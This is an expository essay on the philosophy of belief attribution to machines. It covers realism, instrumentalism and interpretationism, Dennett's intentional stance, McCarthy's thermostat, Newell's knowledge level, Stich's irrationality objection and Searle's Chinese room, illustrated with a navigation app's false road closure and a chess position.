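# Whether the beliefs we attribute to computers are true of them or only help us predict them

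## What it means to say that a computer believes something

A belief attribution is a statement that a person, an animal or a machine believes some proposition. People make such statements about computers every day. On 10 March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the southbound A3, one of Germany's main motorways, as closed between Niedernhausen and the Wiesbaden interchange. The error lasted more than half a day, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*, and many drivers left the motorway for supposed detours that took them into the city at rush hour. A driver stuck in that traffic might have said that the app "thought" the A3 was closed.

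Philosophers have argued about remarks of this kind for decades, often using chess programs as the example. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and used to build chatbots, have renewed the argument. The navigation app is a better starting point than either because it is so simple that nobody has much at stake in whether it has beliefs.

The driver's remark raises three questions. Does it help anyone predict what the app will do? Is it true? If it is true, is that because of an entry in a database, a regularity in the routes, or something else? The first question is easy, because a driver who accepts the remark can expect the app to send southbound trips off the motorway at Niedernhausen, give later arrival times, and go back to normal once someone corrects the mistake. She can work this out without knowing anything about the software. The second question is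 much harder, and people who disagree about it mostly do so because they answer the third differently.

### Attitudes, aboutness and consciousness

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than ordinary English does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as the attitude someone has whenever they take something to be the case. A belief in this sense need not involve doubt, faith or long reflection, and most are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk.

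Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude, which is a stance towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "the A3 is closed" and "die A3 ist gesperrt" express the same one. One driver may believe that the A3 is closed, another may doubt it, and someone who lives beside the motorway may hope so. Reports of these attitudes have a subject, a verb for the attitude, and a that-clause that gives the proposition. If the proposition turns out to be false, a person who believed it has made a mistake, while a person who hoped it was true is only disappointed. This is partly why the word "believe" comes so easily in the Wiesbaden case, where drivers wanted to convey that the app had got something wrong.

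The that-clause specifies what a belief is about, and philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, a term that has nothing special to do with intending to act. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, noticed that a mental state can be about something that doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates the contrast with Cleopatra, who can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist. But a person can admire Sherlock Holmes, who never existed, and a belief can be about a road closure when there is no closure. Brentano concluded that no physical phenomenon has this feature, and philosophers who think that minds are physical have been trying to explain it ever since.

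A second oddity of belief is that it depends on wording. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for one planet, yet someone who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. Likewise, a driver might believe that the A3 is closed but not that the quickest road to her office is closed, because she has never worked out that they are the same road. It is far from obvious that anything in a navigation app could correspond to this difference. When we say what the app "thinks", the choice of wording may be entirely ours.

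Something can also be about a road without believing anything. A red line on a screen is about the A3, but so is a misprint on a paper map, and the paper has no beliefs. Words and pictures can have content because people use them to convey their own thoughts, and some of the people whose thoughts the app conveys may be far removed from it. After a larger wave of false closures in Germany in 2025, a Google spokesperson said that the map's information came from outside providers, public sources and users (Slashdot, *Google Maps Falsely Told Drivers in Germany That Roads Across the Country Were Closed*). A false closure on the map could therefore relay a person's false report, in which case the only uncontroversial belief involved is that person's.

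None of this mentions consciousness, and most parties to the debate argue about belief without first settling whether the believer has any experiences. They have good reason to, because an adult can think of only a few of their vast number of beliefs at any moment. The rest, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) call standing beliefs in *Belief*, persist while nobody is thinking of them. If most human beliefs are like this, then whether something believes that P and whether it has experiences are at least different questions.

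Some philosophers tie belief to conscious experience. Declan Smithies holds that to believe something is to feel conviction about it or to be disposed to feel it, and on that view the navigation app would have no beliefs. But this looks like a minority position. In PhilPapers' 2020 survey, 717 philosophers answered a question about what aboutness rests on (*Grounds of intentionality*). About 35 per cent accepted or leaned towards causes or functions, 15 per cent towards interpretation, and 13 per cent towards conscious experience. The question covered aboutness in general, not belief in particular, so the figures are only a rough guide.

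### Five positions on belief

Realism about belief is the view that there are facts about who believes what, and that these facts make belief attributions true or false. In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described the strong form of this view, in which whether a person has a certain belief is an internal matter, like whether she has a certain virus, and outsiders can only make good guesses about it. He contrasted this with the view that having a belief is more like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on what the person asking is interested in.

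Realism implies that there is an answer to whether the app believes something, but it doesn't settle what the answer is or what sort of fact would determine it. That fact need not be in the head. Lynne Rudder Baker, for example, held that beliefs are genuine states of whole persons, determined by what they would do, say and think.

Representationalism is the most popular account of what belief is. On this view, to believe that P is to have an internal state that represents P and plays the right causal role. The believer must be able to use the state to draw conclusions and to work out how to get what it wants. A sentence stored in the brain that could not be used in these ways would not be a belief.

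Suppose the app holds an entry marking the A3 as closed, and its route search uses that entry. The app then has a state that stands for the closure and affects what it does. Is that enough for belief? Fred Dretske, one of the main representationalists, discussed a similar case. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downwards, so the magnets guide the bacteria into deep water, away from the oxygen that poisons them. Dretske was willing to say that the magnets represent the direction of safe water, but not that the bacteria have beliefs, because he thought belief requires an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. By that standard, the app represents the closure but does not believe that the road is closed. But Dretske also thought that exactly how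 much structure belief requires was a matter of where to draw a verbal boundary, so this conclusion is not a firm one.

Eliminativism is the view that neither people nor machines have beliefs. Its best-known defender, Paul Churchland, argued in 1981 that when we talk about beliefs and desires we are using a primitive theory of behaviour, and that neuroscience will replace it much as modern chemistry replaced the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. We may go on using the word "belief", as we still speak of the sun going down. On this view, the app did not believe that the A3 was closed, and neither did any of the drivers who turned off at Niedernhausen.

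Instrumentalism about belief is the view that belief attributions are tools for prediction, to be judged by their usefulness and not by whether they describe real states. Hard instrumentalists agree with eliminativists that beliefs do not exist, but add that it is useful to talk as if they did. Soft instrumentalists allow beliefs a lesser kind of reality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to that of the equator. The equator is not a physical object, yet saying that a country lies on it says something true about the country's position. A hard instrumentalist would therefore regard the driver's remark as strictly false but useful, while a soft instrumentalist could call it true, provided that nobody takes it as a report of an object inside the app.

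Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief if and only if the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns it that belief. Its two leading advocates, Dennett and Donald Davidson, would probably disagree about whether a route-planning app has beliefs. Davidson started from the task of understanding a stranger whose language one does not know. For him, a believer must make meaningful utterances that an interpreter could in principle come to understand, and a route planner hardly does that.

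Dennett's test is whether we can predict what a thing does by treating it as a rational agent, a method he called the intentional stance. In *True Believers* he allowed that the method works even on a thermostat, which shuts off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. But the same paper reserves the title of believer for systems whose behaviour the method predicts reliably and in great volume. The app's behaviour is narrow, and the rule "It leaves out any road marked closed" predicts its detours just as well as attributing a belief does, in about as many words. An interpretationist who says the app has a belief is therefore claiming very little about it.

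These five views overlap. Representationalism is a kind of realism, hard instrumentalism is a kind of eliminativism, and Dennett claimed to be both a realist and an interpretationist. For machines, the most important division is between those who would look for the belief inside the system and those who think there is nothing to find beyond its actual and possible behavior. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that in the older literature, thermostats and chess computers had beliefs only on views of the second kind, or else in a derivative sense. They add that language models may challenge this assumption, since a machine with rich enough internal representations could also count as a believer under representationalism.

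### Useful descriptions and true ones

A statement can keep giving the right predictions and still not be true. Science often relies on such statements. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. To apply it to the Earth and the Moon, one can treat each as a point mass, as though all its mass were at its centre. Neither body is like that. But the assumption is a good enough first approximation for many calculations, as Peter Smith remarked in a 1988 review that Dennett quotes in *Real Patterns* (1991).

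Treating the Earth as a point mass gets the Moon's orbit roughly right, but the Earth is not a point, and this matters when we try to explain the tides. The Moon pulls on the near side of the Earth about 7 per cent harder than on the far side, and this difference raises the tides. A point has no near or far side, so someone who took the point mass literally could not explain them.

Dretske drew a different conclusion from the same physics. He pointed out that the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, but the sum of those pulls does act through a point, so one can be a realist about centres of gravity as long as one is clear about what they are. The two remarks are compatible. It is useful but false to say that all the Moon's mass is at its centre, while the statement that the resultant force acts through this point is a truth about something abstract. The arithmetic can be the same in both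 cases, so knowing that a description works is not enough to tell whether it is a useful falsehood or a truth of this kind.

The same is true of the driver's remark. It may be an idealisation, in which case we should expect it to fail somewhere, plausibly in how the app responds to contrary evidence. A person who believed that the A3 was closed and then saw cars moving freely along it would be surprised and would change her mind within seconds. The closure stayed on Google's map for more than half a day. The head of Wiesbaden's transport department found the slow correction especially baffling, as it would have been in a person. Alternatively, the remark may be a truth about a pattern in the app's routes, which doesn't imply that the app can be surprised. The remark's success in predicting detours is consistent with both readings.

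It also fits the rival description, that the data marked the road as closed and the route search left out closed roads. Both descriptions predicted the same detours on 10 March, so the detours don't support one over the other. A representationalist would expect this. On that view, behaviour is evidence about the inner state, sometimes very good evidence, but different inner arrangements can produce the same behaviour.

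Dennett himself insisted that a method's success at prediction needs explaining. He imagined that astrology really did work on some people. We could call those people astrological systems and use horoscopes to predict them, but we would still want to know why the horoscopes worked, and the astrologers might be the people least able to tell us.

Interpretationists reject the inference from "we do not yet know why the strategy works" to "so the computer might not really believe anything". Dennett held that anything the strategy predicts well enough is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". If he is right, the search for the mechanism is worthwhile, but it can show only what makes a believer possible, not that there was no believer after all.

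Mandelbaum and Ballarini explain this family of views with the example of extraversion. A person is an extravert if she seeks out company, talks to strangers and livens up at parties, and would go on doing so in all the usual circumstances. No single inner state is also required. Once we know all this about her, it would be peculiar to ask whether she is really extraverted or only predictable as if she were. On this view, the point-mass comparison is misleading because there is no more accurate account of the same facts for a belief attribution to fall short of. Smith likewise observed that Dennett did not regard belief attributions as rough versions of something better said in other terms.

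Much depends on whether belief is more like a virus, which is a state inside a person, or more like extraversion, which is a pattern in how a person behaves. Ordinary intuition supports both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines an alien called Rudolfo who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic activist. It seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is happening inside his head. But a Muscovite in 1937 could believe that Stalin's purges were wrong and never act on it. The interpretationist can reply that he would have spoken up in a safer country, and that this is part of the pattern. The reply is fair, but it makes belief harder to establish. If the pattern includes what a system would do in situations that never arise, then even a long record of successful predictions is only a sample of it,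 and half a day of detours around Wiesbaden is a small one.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought philosophers demanded too much precision from the word "belief". In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he complained of a "Socratic inquisition" that demands a test for belief in every conceivable state of the world. He argued that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories. That would explain why a driver can understand "the app thinks the road is closed" perfectly well without being able to say exactly what it takes for an app to think something.

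Suppose a navigation app sends drivers on detours around the A3. We could say the app believes that the A3 is closed, or only that drivers should avoid it. Both attributions predict the same detours. A representationalist will want to look at the software, expecting that what is there may favour one over the other. Dennett and Davidson, both interpretationists, held that where two interpretations are equally good, there may be no fact about which is correct.

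## Predicting machines by their beliefs, 1971 to 1982

In his first account of the matter, *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour someone can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. A chess computer's opponent can therefore be right to treat it as an intentional system while a repairman is also right to treat it as a faulty appliance.

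Dennett called these strategies stances. Someone taking the physical stance predicts a system's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance predicts it from what the system's makers built or programmed it to do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett explained all three with a chess computer but gave no specific chess position, so here is a simple one.

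### Three predictions of one chess move

A computer is playing Black, with a king on g8, a rook on a8, a bishop on d6 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. White moves the rook to e8, giving check. Black's king has nowhere to go, which leaves two legal replies. Black can capture the undefended white rook with its own rook, or block the check by moving the bishop to f8, in which case White can take the undefended rook on a8. The question is whether the computer will capture, as any competent player would.

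A predictor who takes the physical stance needs the state of every component and the electrical input that White's move produces. She traces the effects through the circuits until the machine prints a reply, and she doesn't need to know chess. Dennett thought this would work in principle but called it a "pointless and herculean labor", because a computer has far too many variables. Her prediction can fail if she measures something wrongly, or if the machine contains a device that amplifies random quantum events. But the physical stance takes almost no effort when the fault is obvious. Anyone who sees that a computer is unplugged can predict that it won't reply, which neither of the other stances would reveal.

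To predict the move from the design stance, she needs to know the program. Suppose it lists Black's legal replies, finds the answer to each that gains White the most material, and adds up each side's remaining pieces, with 5 points for a rook, 3 for a bishop and 1 for a pawn. It then plays the reply that leaves Black furthest ahead. After the capture, Black has 11 points and White has 3. After the block and the loss of the rook, Black has 6 and White has 8, so the program captures. She can work this out without knowing whether the machine runs on transistors or relays.

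This program is a toy, but Dennett reported that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict in this way. A design-stance prediction also assumes that nothing breaks. If a faulty memory cell made a8 read as empty, the toy program would find only one legal reply, which is to block with the bishop.

The intentional stance requires much less. The predictor has to know the rules of chess and the current position. She also has to know that the computer has information about the position and that its goals include winning pieces and avoiding checkmate. She then works out the best move for a player with that information and those goals, which here takes a second or two. But she has to assume that the machine works as designed and that the design is a good one.

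The second assumption can fail even when the computer works exactly as designed. Suppose the programmer, to save time, had made the computer answer every check with the first legal block it finds. It would put the bishop on f8 and lose a rook. The opponent who reasoned from beliefs and desires would have been wrong, but someone who had read the program would have predicted the move.

A forced reply also makes the intentional stance look more reliable than it usually is. In most positions several moves are reasonable, and the computer may be better than its opponent at choosing among them, which makes its choice harder to predict. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious" and credited their success to the programmers. He defended the method on the grounds that no other was manageable against the best machines.

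The faulty memory cell raises a difficulty for Dennett's view that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. If the opponent learned that the computer had no record of its rook on a8, she could predict the block by attributing a false belief to the computer. Similarly, McCarthy observed in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* that we can often predict human malfunctions as the result of false beliefs. We can also notice that an alarm clock runs slow, and predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. McCarthy suggested that the intentional stance might be a kind of design stance, since a system with limited information and computing power has to be organised in a certain way to achieve its goals.

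### How the intentional strategy works

Dennett reduced the procedure to three rules in 1981, which Stephen Stich quotes in "Dennett on Intentional Systems", a critical essay from the early 1980s now in his collected papers (Stich 2011). The first is to attribute the beliefs the system ought to have, given what it can perceive, what it needs to know and what has happened to it. The second is to attribute the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the practical ways of meeting them. The third is to predict that it will do whatever is rational for something with those beliefs and desires. For a chess computer, its makers' purpose has to take the place of biological needs.

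Dennett's example from 1971 is a mouse that can see a cat waiting on its left and some cheese on its right. We suppose that it believes the cat and the cheese are where it sees them, and that it wants to eat and to avoid the cat. We can then predict that it will go right without knowing anything about experiments with mice in mazes.

The mouse also has to draw conclusions from its beliefs. It might believe that there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat on the left it had better not go left, but we can't use these beliefs to predict what it will do unless it puts them together. Dennett argued that without assuming that a creature is rational, we could never rule out that it will do something utterly stupid in the face of its beliefs, and attributing beliefs to it would have no predictive power.

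Dennett's theory also relies on rationality to work out which beliefs and desires a person has. A man's standing under a tree is a sign that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and a sign that he wants to stay dry only if he thinks the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett escaped this circle by holding that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. If a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person didn't hear, doesn't speak English, or has different priorities, and only then question his rationality.

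This makes it easy to defend almost any attribution after the event. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected for this reason that claims about beliefs were empty. Dennett replied that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. Anyone could check that prediction, and it could turn out false, so it isn't empty. But Dennett conceded that it is not much of a result in psychology, because it would hold equally for any Martians we could talk to. The prediction doesn't rely on any particular account of how the mathematicians work inside, so it cannot confirm or refute one.

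In 1971 Dennett declined to say whether the chess computer had beliefs. He wrote that doubts about whether it "really has beliefs and desires" were misplaced, because his definition of an intentional system doesn't say that it does. Whether we call what we attribute to it beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", we will make the same predictions. The decision to predict its behavior this way is pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong". This is instrumentalism about the method, and it leaves open whether there is more to belief than the method's success.

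People who are uneasy about saying that a computer believes something often say instead that it has information. Dennett did not think this milder wording avoided the question. He gave the example of a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheikh has the information in one sense, but he can't use it to decide anything. A chess computer must have its information in a stronger sense, which is already close to belief.

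Dennett also did not think that science could stop at the intentional stance. A theory that explains behaviour by messages and commands inside the brain assumes the intelligence it is supposed to explain, since something has to understand the messages. He called this assumption a loan of intelligence, which the theorist repays by finding a mechanism that does the work without an inner reader to understand them. So even in his most pragmatic paper, Dennett expected researchers to look inside, though he denied that anyone had to wait for their findings before making predictions.

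Later in the 1970s Dennett sounded more like an outright instrumentalist. Stich quotes him writing in 1978 of the "idealized fictions" of a calculus for predicting action, and in 1981 of the beliefs of everyday psychology as "abstracta", meaning things that exist only as part of a calculation. But the same 1981 paper placed the ordinary notion of belief midway between abstracta and the concrete entities that a scientific theory posits. Stich complained that Dennett's position kept changing, and it changed again when Dennett later argued that beliefs are real patterns.

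### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, distinguished between whether attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate and whether it is useful. It is legitimate if it gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand how the machine is built, explain or predict what it does, or repair or improve it. He used a thermostat as an example of a machine to which we can legitimately attribute beliefs, although doing so is hardly worthwhile.

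The thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree warmer than the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree colder, and leaves it alone in between. McCarthy credited it with three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also credited it with one goal, that the room should be OK. He wrote that it has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. In his view, it need not understand the concept of "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language, not to the thermostat.

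McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to attribute beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. (The philosopher John Searle responded in 1980.) But McCarthy did find some use in attributing beliefs, because the same three apply to all thermostats, even though they measure temperature by many different mechanisms.

Attributing beliefs to machines can also help us repair them. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the room was cold or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither was mistaken. One of the controllers had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. McCarthy was even willing to say that a thermostat with its wires cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because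 saying so might help someone fix it.

It is less clear than McCarthy suggested that the thermostat passes the legitimacy test. If a guest believes the room is too cold, she may put on a jumper, close a window or complain, whereas attributing that belief to a thermostat lets us predict only that it will send a signal to the furnace. McCarthy would not have accepted this objection. He attributed mental qualities one at a time, and said he would not try to answer people who say that a machine must also do X before it can have any. In his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* he compared counting the thermostat as a believer to including 1 in the number system. Leaving it out to reassure sceptics would be like starting the numbers at 2. The comparison helps if even the simplest systems can have some degree of belief, but sceptics deny that they can.

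McCarthy's stronger examples were complicated programs. Suppose a shared computer won't run one user's job. Perhaps the system believes that he has used up his quota, that he has just had his turn, or that his program needs something unavailable. McCarthy noted that a technician can often test these hypotheses while knowing little about how the system works internally. They would still be useful if she had the complete program, because she usually can't observe its current state, a simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations would give her a general statement about what the program does.

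These reasons all concern the limits of what we can know and calculate. On their own they would make McCarthy an instrumentalist too, but he also wanted to define mental qualities in terms of a machine's states. He wrote *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. For a thermostat, one can list by hand which states go with which sentences. McCarthy thought no single formula could do this for every machine in every environment, so he gave criteria for judging any proposed *B*. He called this a second-order definition.

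A good *B* assigns the machine a set of beliefs that includes the obvious consequences of some of those beliefs. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and change sensibly as information comes in. They should explain the machine's behavior as an attempt to reach its goals. There should be no more of them than this explanation requires, which is why we attribute none to a stone.

Two different assignments might both meet these criteria. McCarthy's rule was that a machine has a belief only if every reasonably good assignment includes it. His thermostat, for example, could be given a belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, instead of three beliefs, and he wasn't sure which scheme was better. A thermostat that believes the room is at 17 degrees and should be at 20 presumably also believes that it is too cold. That belief is in both schemes, so it meets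 McCarthy's rule, while the belief about 17 degrees does not.

McCarthy expected that two different sets of beliefs would rarely explain a machine's behavior equally well. Someone who breaks a coded message can seldom prove that no other solution exists, but a second solution almost never turns up unless the message is very short. By the same reasoning, a machine with a long and varied record should leave little room for rival interpretations, while a thermostat's behavior, like a very short message, may fit several. McCarthy gave no proof of this, but he offered as evidence that we don't find unresolvable ambiguities in what our acquaintances believe.

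McCarthy said that Dennett's reasons for attributing mental qualities to machines were very similar to his own, but thought Dennett had credited chess programs with too much. Dennett had imagined an opponent wondering whether the computer knew about her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. The programs McCarthy knew had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and he blamed many of their weaknesses on this. None could represent that Black has a weak pawn and that White might cramp Black's position by attacking it.

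McCarthy also distinguished believing a law of logic from merely using it. He held that a machine believes such a law only if it has a language in which it can express sentences about sentences. Many programs of the time could infer B from A and "if A then B", but they could not reason about their own ability to do it. Dennett, by contrast, had said that for prediction we may give a mouse either a belief that cats are to be avoided or a rule that takes it straight from seeing a cat to going the other way. McCarthy's distinction depends on what is inside the machine, and his main complaint about Dennett was also about internal workings. In comments on *True Believers* later in 1979, he called Dennett's justification perhaps "overly pragmatist" and asked for more analysis of how physical systems represent beliefs.

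### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, reached a similar theory from the practice of programming. He presented it in August 1980 as the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 1982. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) asked what a system has when it has knowledge. His colleagues used "representation" almost technically, for data structures and the operations that read and write them, but they used "knowledge" loosely, for whatever a representation has.

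A puzzle he discussed illustrates the difference. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the rest with dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares. The problem looks hopelessly long if we represent it as all the ways of laying dominoes, but if we represent the same board by the number of squares of each colour, we can see at once that it can't be covered. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, while every domino needs one of each.

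Newell proposed that computers have a knowledge level above the program level. Engineers already describe a computer as a set of electronic devices, as circuits, as logic, and as a program. They can define each level without mentioning the others, so a programmer need not know about logic circuits, and they can also reduce each level to the one below. The law of behaviour at the knowledge level, which *The Knowledge Level* calls the principle of rationality, is that an agent will select an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

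In the chess position, one program might store the contents of all sixty-four squares and another only a list of the pieces. Although the programs differ, they are alike at the knowledge level, because both know that White's rook is undefended and both have the goal of winning pieces. The principle therefore predicts that both will capture the rook.

So far this is the intentional stance under another name, but Newell and Dennett disagreed about what such descriptions are about. In 1971, Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy. Newell, the furthest of the three writers from instrumentalism, held that the levels of a computer system reflect the nature of the physical world and are not just an observer's point of view. He therefore put knowledge in the machine, though not as a particular data structure, which would belong to the level below.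 An observer can describe this knowledge without knowing how the machine stores anything.

His case depends on how closely the knowledge level resembles the levels beneath it. Someone who knows a program and its input can work out the output without thinking about circuits, as long as nothing breaks. McCarthy had pointed out a year earlier that mental descriptions of people leave out too much for us to fully predict behaviour from them, even when the underlying mechanism is deterministic. The computer that answers every check with a block is a small example, since nothing it knows about the position explains why it puts the bishop on f8. An incomplete level might still be real, but we have less reason to trust it than engineers have to trust the program level.

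Newell also said that researchers in artificial intelligence already thought about knowledge in this way, and that what works in practice is a source of evidence about intelligent systems. That is a good reason to keep the concept, but an instrumentalist would keep it for the same reason.

### Stich's objection from irrationality

Stich thought Dennett had the wrong account of how we understand one another. Suppose a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change. On Dennett's procedure, the customer should first wonder whether the boy believes that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or wants to cheat her. But she will assume that he isn't very good at sums yet. In another of Stich's cases, an astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. We can easily say what he believed and where his reasoning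 went wrong. But an ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it could not have made this mistake.

Perfect rationality looks even more remote in chess. The game is finite and both players see the whole board, so the rules and the position determine the best result each player can force. A perfectly rational player who knew the rules and the position would never throw away a winning position, but every human player sometimes does, and so did every chess computer of the time.

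Dennett had already acknowledged in 1971 that no actual system is perfectly rational, and that we go on attributing beliefs to a mouse after we have tricked it into a stupid one. But he refused to build a permitted amount of error into the concept of belief. He imagined a population of poor chess players whose games contain, on average, three illegal moves that neither side notices. We would say they are playing chess and breaking its rules, not playing a different game whose rules allow three illegal moves. In the same way, a person who contradicts himself has broken a rule that applies to all believers. To predict the errors themselves, we have to stop talking about beliefs and use the design or physical stance.

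Stich called this the hard line and rejected it. He said we can coherently describe a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. Psychologists had begun to study systematic errors in reasoning and described their results in terms of what people believed. If Dennett were right, their hypotheses would make no sense.

A second defence was Dennett's argument that natural selection can be trusted to produce creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs, and false ones can be useful. An animal that falls ill after one meal may then treat all similar food as poisonous. Many of its beliefs about that food will be false, but they will do it little harm if there is plenty else to eat, and its caution may save its life.

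By 1981 Dennett had softened his position. In a passage that Stich quotes, he granted that we correct our attributions with generalisations learned from experience, but insisted that these are "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework". On this view, we start by assuming that an agent is ideally rational, then allow for the failings we have observed. This accounts for the lemonade stand example, since everyone knows that children make mistakes in arithmetic.

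Stich preferred this version but thought it no longer needed the ideal. In his own account, we measure other people against ourselves. We understand the boy's mistake because we have made similar ones. But if a safety worker sees the red light, remembers that it means he must evacuate the building, and says that it just never occurred to him to do so, we suspect a hidden motive, because we can't imagine failing in that way.

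If Dennett is right, attributing beliefs should work for any machine that is rational enough. On Stich's account, it should work best for machines that make the kinds of mistakes we make, and a machine that made strange mistakes would be hard to describe in terms of beliefs even if it seldom made them. Stich's account seems to fit everyday speech better. But he agreed that attributing beliefs fails when someone is extremely irrational, so part of Dennett's claim still holds.

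Stich also doubted the instrumentalism itself. In a 1980 reply to him, Dennett allowed that some startling discoveries could upset our view of people as believers, such as finding that some people were puppets remotely controlled by Martians. But Stich pointed out that we could still predict the puppets just as well from the intentional stance. If having beliefs meant only that attributing them helps us predict behavior, finding the Martians should not change our view of the puppets as believers.

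## Objections that a useful attribution can be false, 1980 to 1992

Stich's Martian puppets are a problem for the view that having beliefs is just being predictable in a certain way. During the 1980s other philosophers developed such cases in more detail. In each case, attributing beliefs to something predicts its behaviour very well, but the philosopher claims that the attribution is false because of how the behaviour comes about.

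### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, began with a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle objected to what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands the story and has other mental states. He had no objection to using such programs to test theories of the mind.

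Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the rules a program. He follows the rules and hands back symbols, which they call answers. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, even though he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

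Suppose the Chinese story is the one about the burned hamburger. A reader outside would say that whoever is in the room believes the customer left without eating. She could use this attribution to predict answers to further questions, such as whether the customer enjoyed his meal. But Searle has no such belief, because he doesn't know the story is about a restaurant.

Searle argued that if running a program were enough for understanding, anyone who ran it would understand, but he could run the program without understanding. He concluded that no program is enough by itself, since he could follow the rules of any other program in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument as an attempt to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think. Searle's 1980 paper makes the narrower claim that nothing thinks solely because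 it runs the right program. He allowed that brains are machines, that they too run programs in some sense, and that something made of other materials might think.

The best reply to Searle came from Berkeley, where people argued that the man is only one component and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, neither would the system. McCarthy defended the Berkeley reply the same year by comparing the case to Jekyll and Hyde, the two characters who share a body in Robert Louis Stevenson's story. He held that Jekyll could understand Chinese even if Hyde didn't, given certain other conditions. Jekyll and Hyde take turns, however, while in Searle's case one character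 carries out the program that specifies the other.

Searle's answer assumes that if a man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him does. That may be false, because parts often have properties that the whole lacks. A man's heart may weigh 300 grams, for example, though the man doesn't. But Searle also pointed out that the only reason to think the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the question at issue. So the room shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about, but it doesn't show that nothing else in the room understands. To show that, Searle needs the further premise that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics, which means that rules about the shapes of symbols never give the symbols a meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists this premise as one of his two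 key claims.

Researchers at Yale suggested that a computer's symbols might have meaning if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms, because the symbols would then have causal connections to the things they stood for. Searle imagined himself inside the robot and replied that he wouldn't know which symbols came from the camera. His reply has the same weakness as before, since nobody had claimed that the man inside would know.

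Searle's concession about robots matters more for belief attribution than his Chinese room does. He wrote that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, it would be rational to suppose that it had mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. We would give up the supposition if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. Critics said that we have only behaviour to go on with other people too. Searle replied that his question was what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. Someone who agrees with him can therefore use the intentional stance, and treat its success as evidence of belief, while denying that belief consists in this success.

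### Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

In the same paper, Searle disputed McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has beliefs. He held that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He admitted that he was asserting this without argument, but it mattered to him because psychology needs to distinguish minds from other things. He thought this distinction has to be "intrinsic to the systems", because if it depended on the observer, anyone could decide that hurricanes have minds and people don't.

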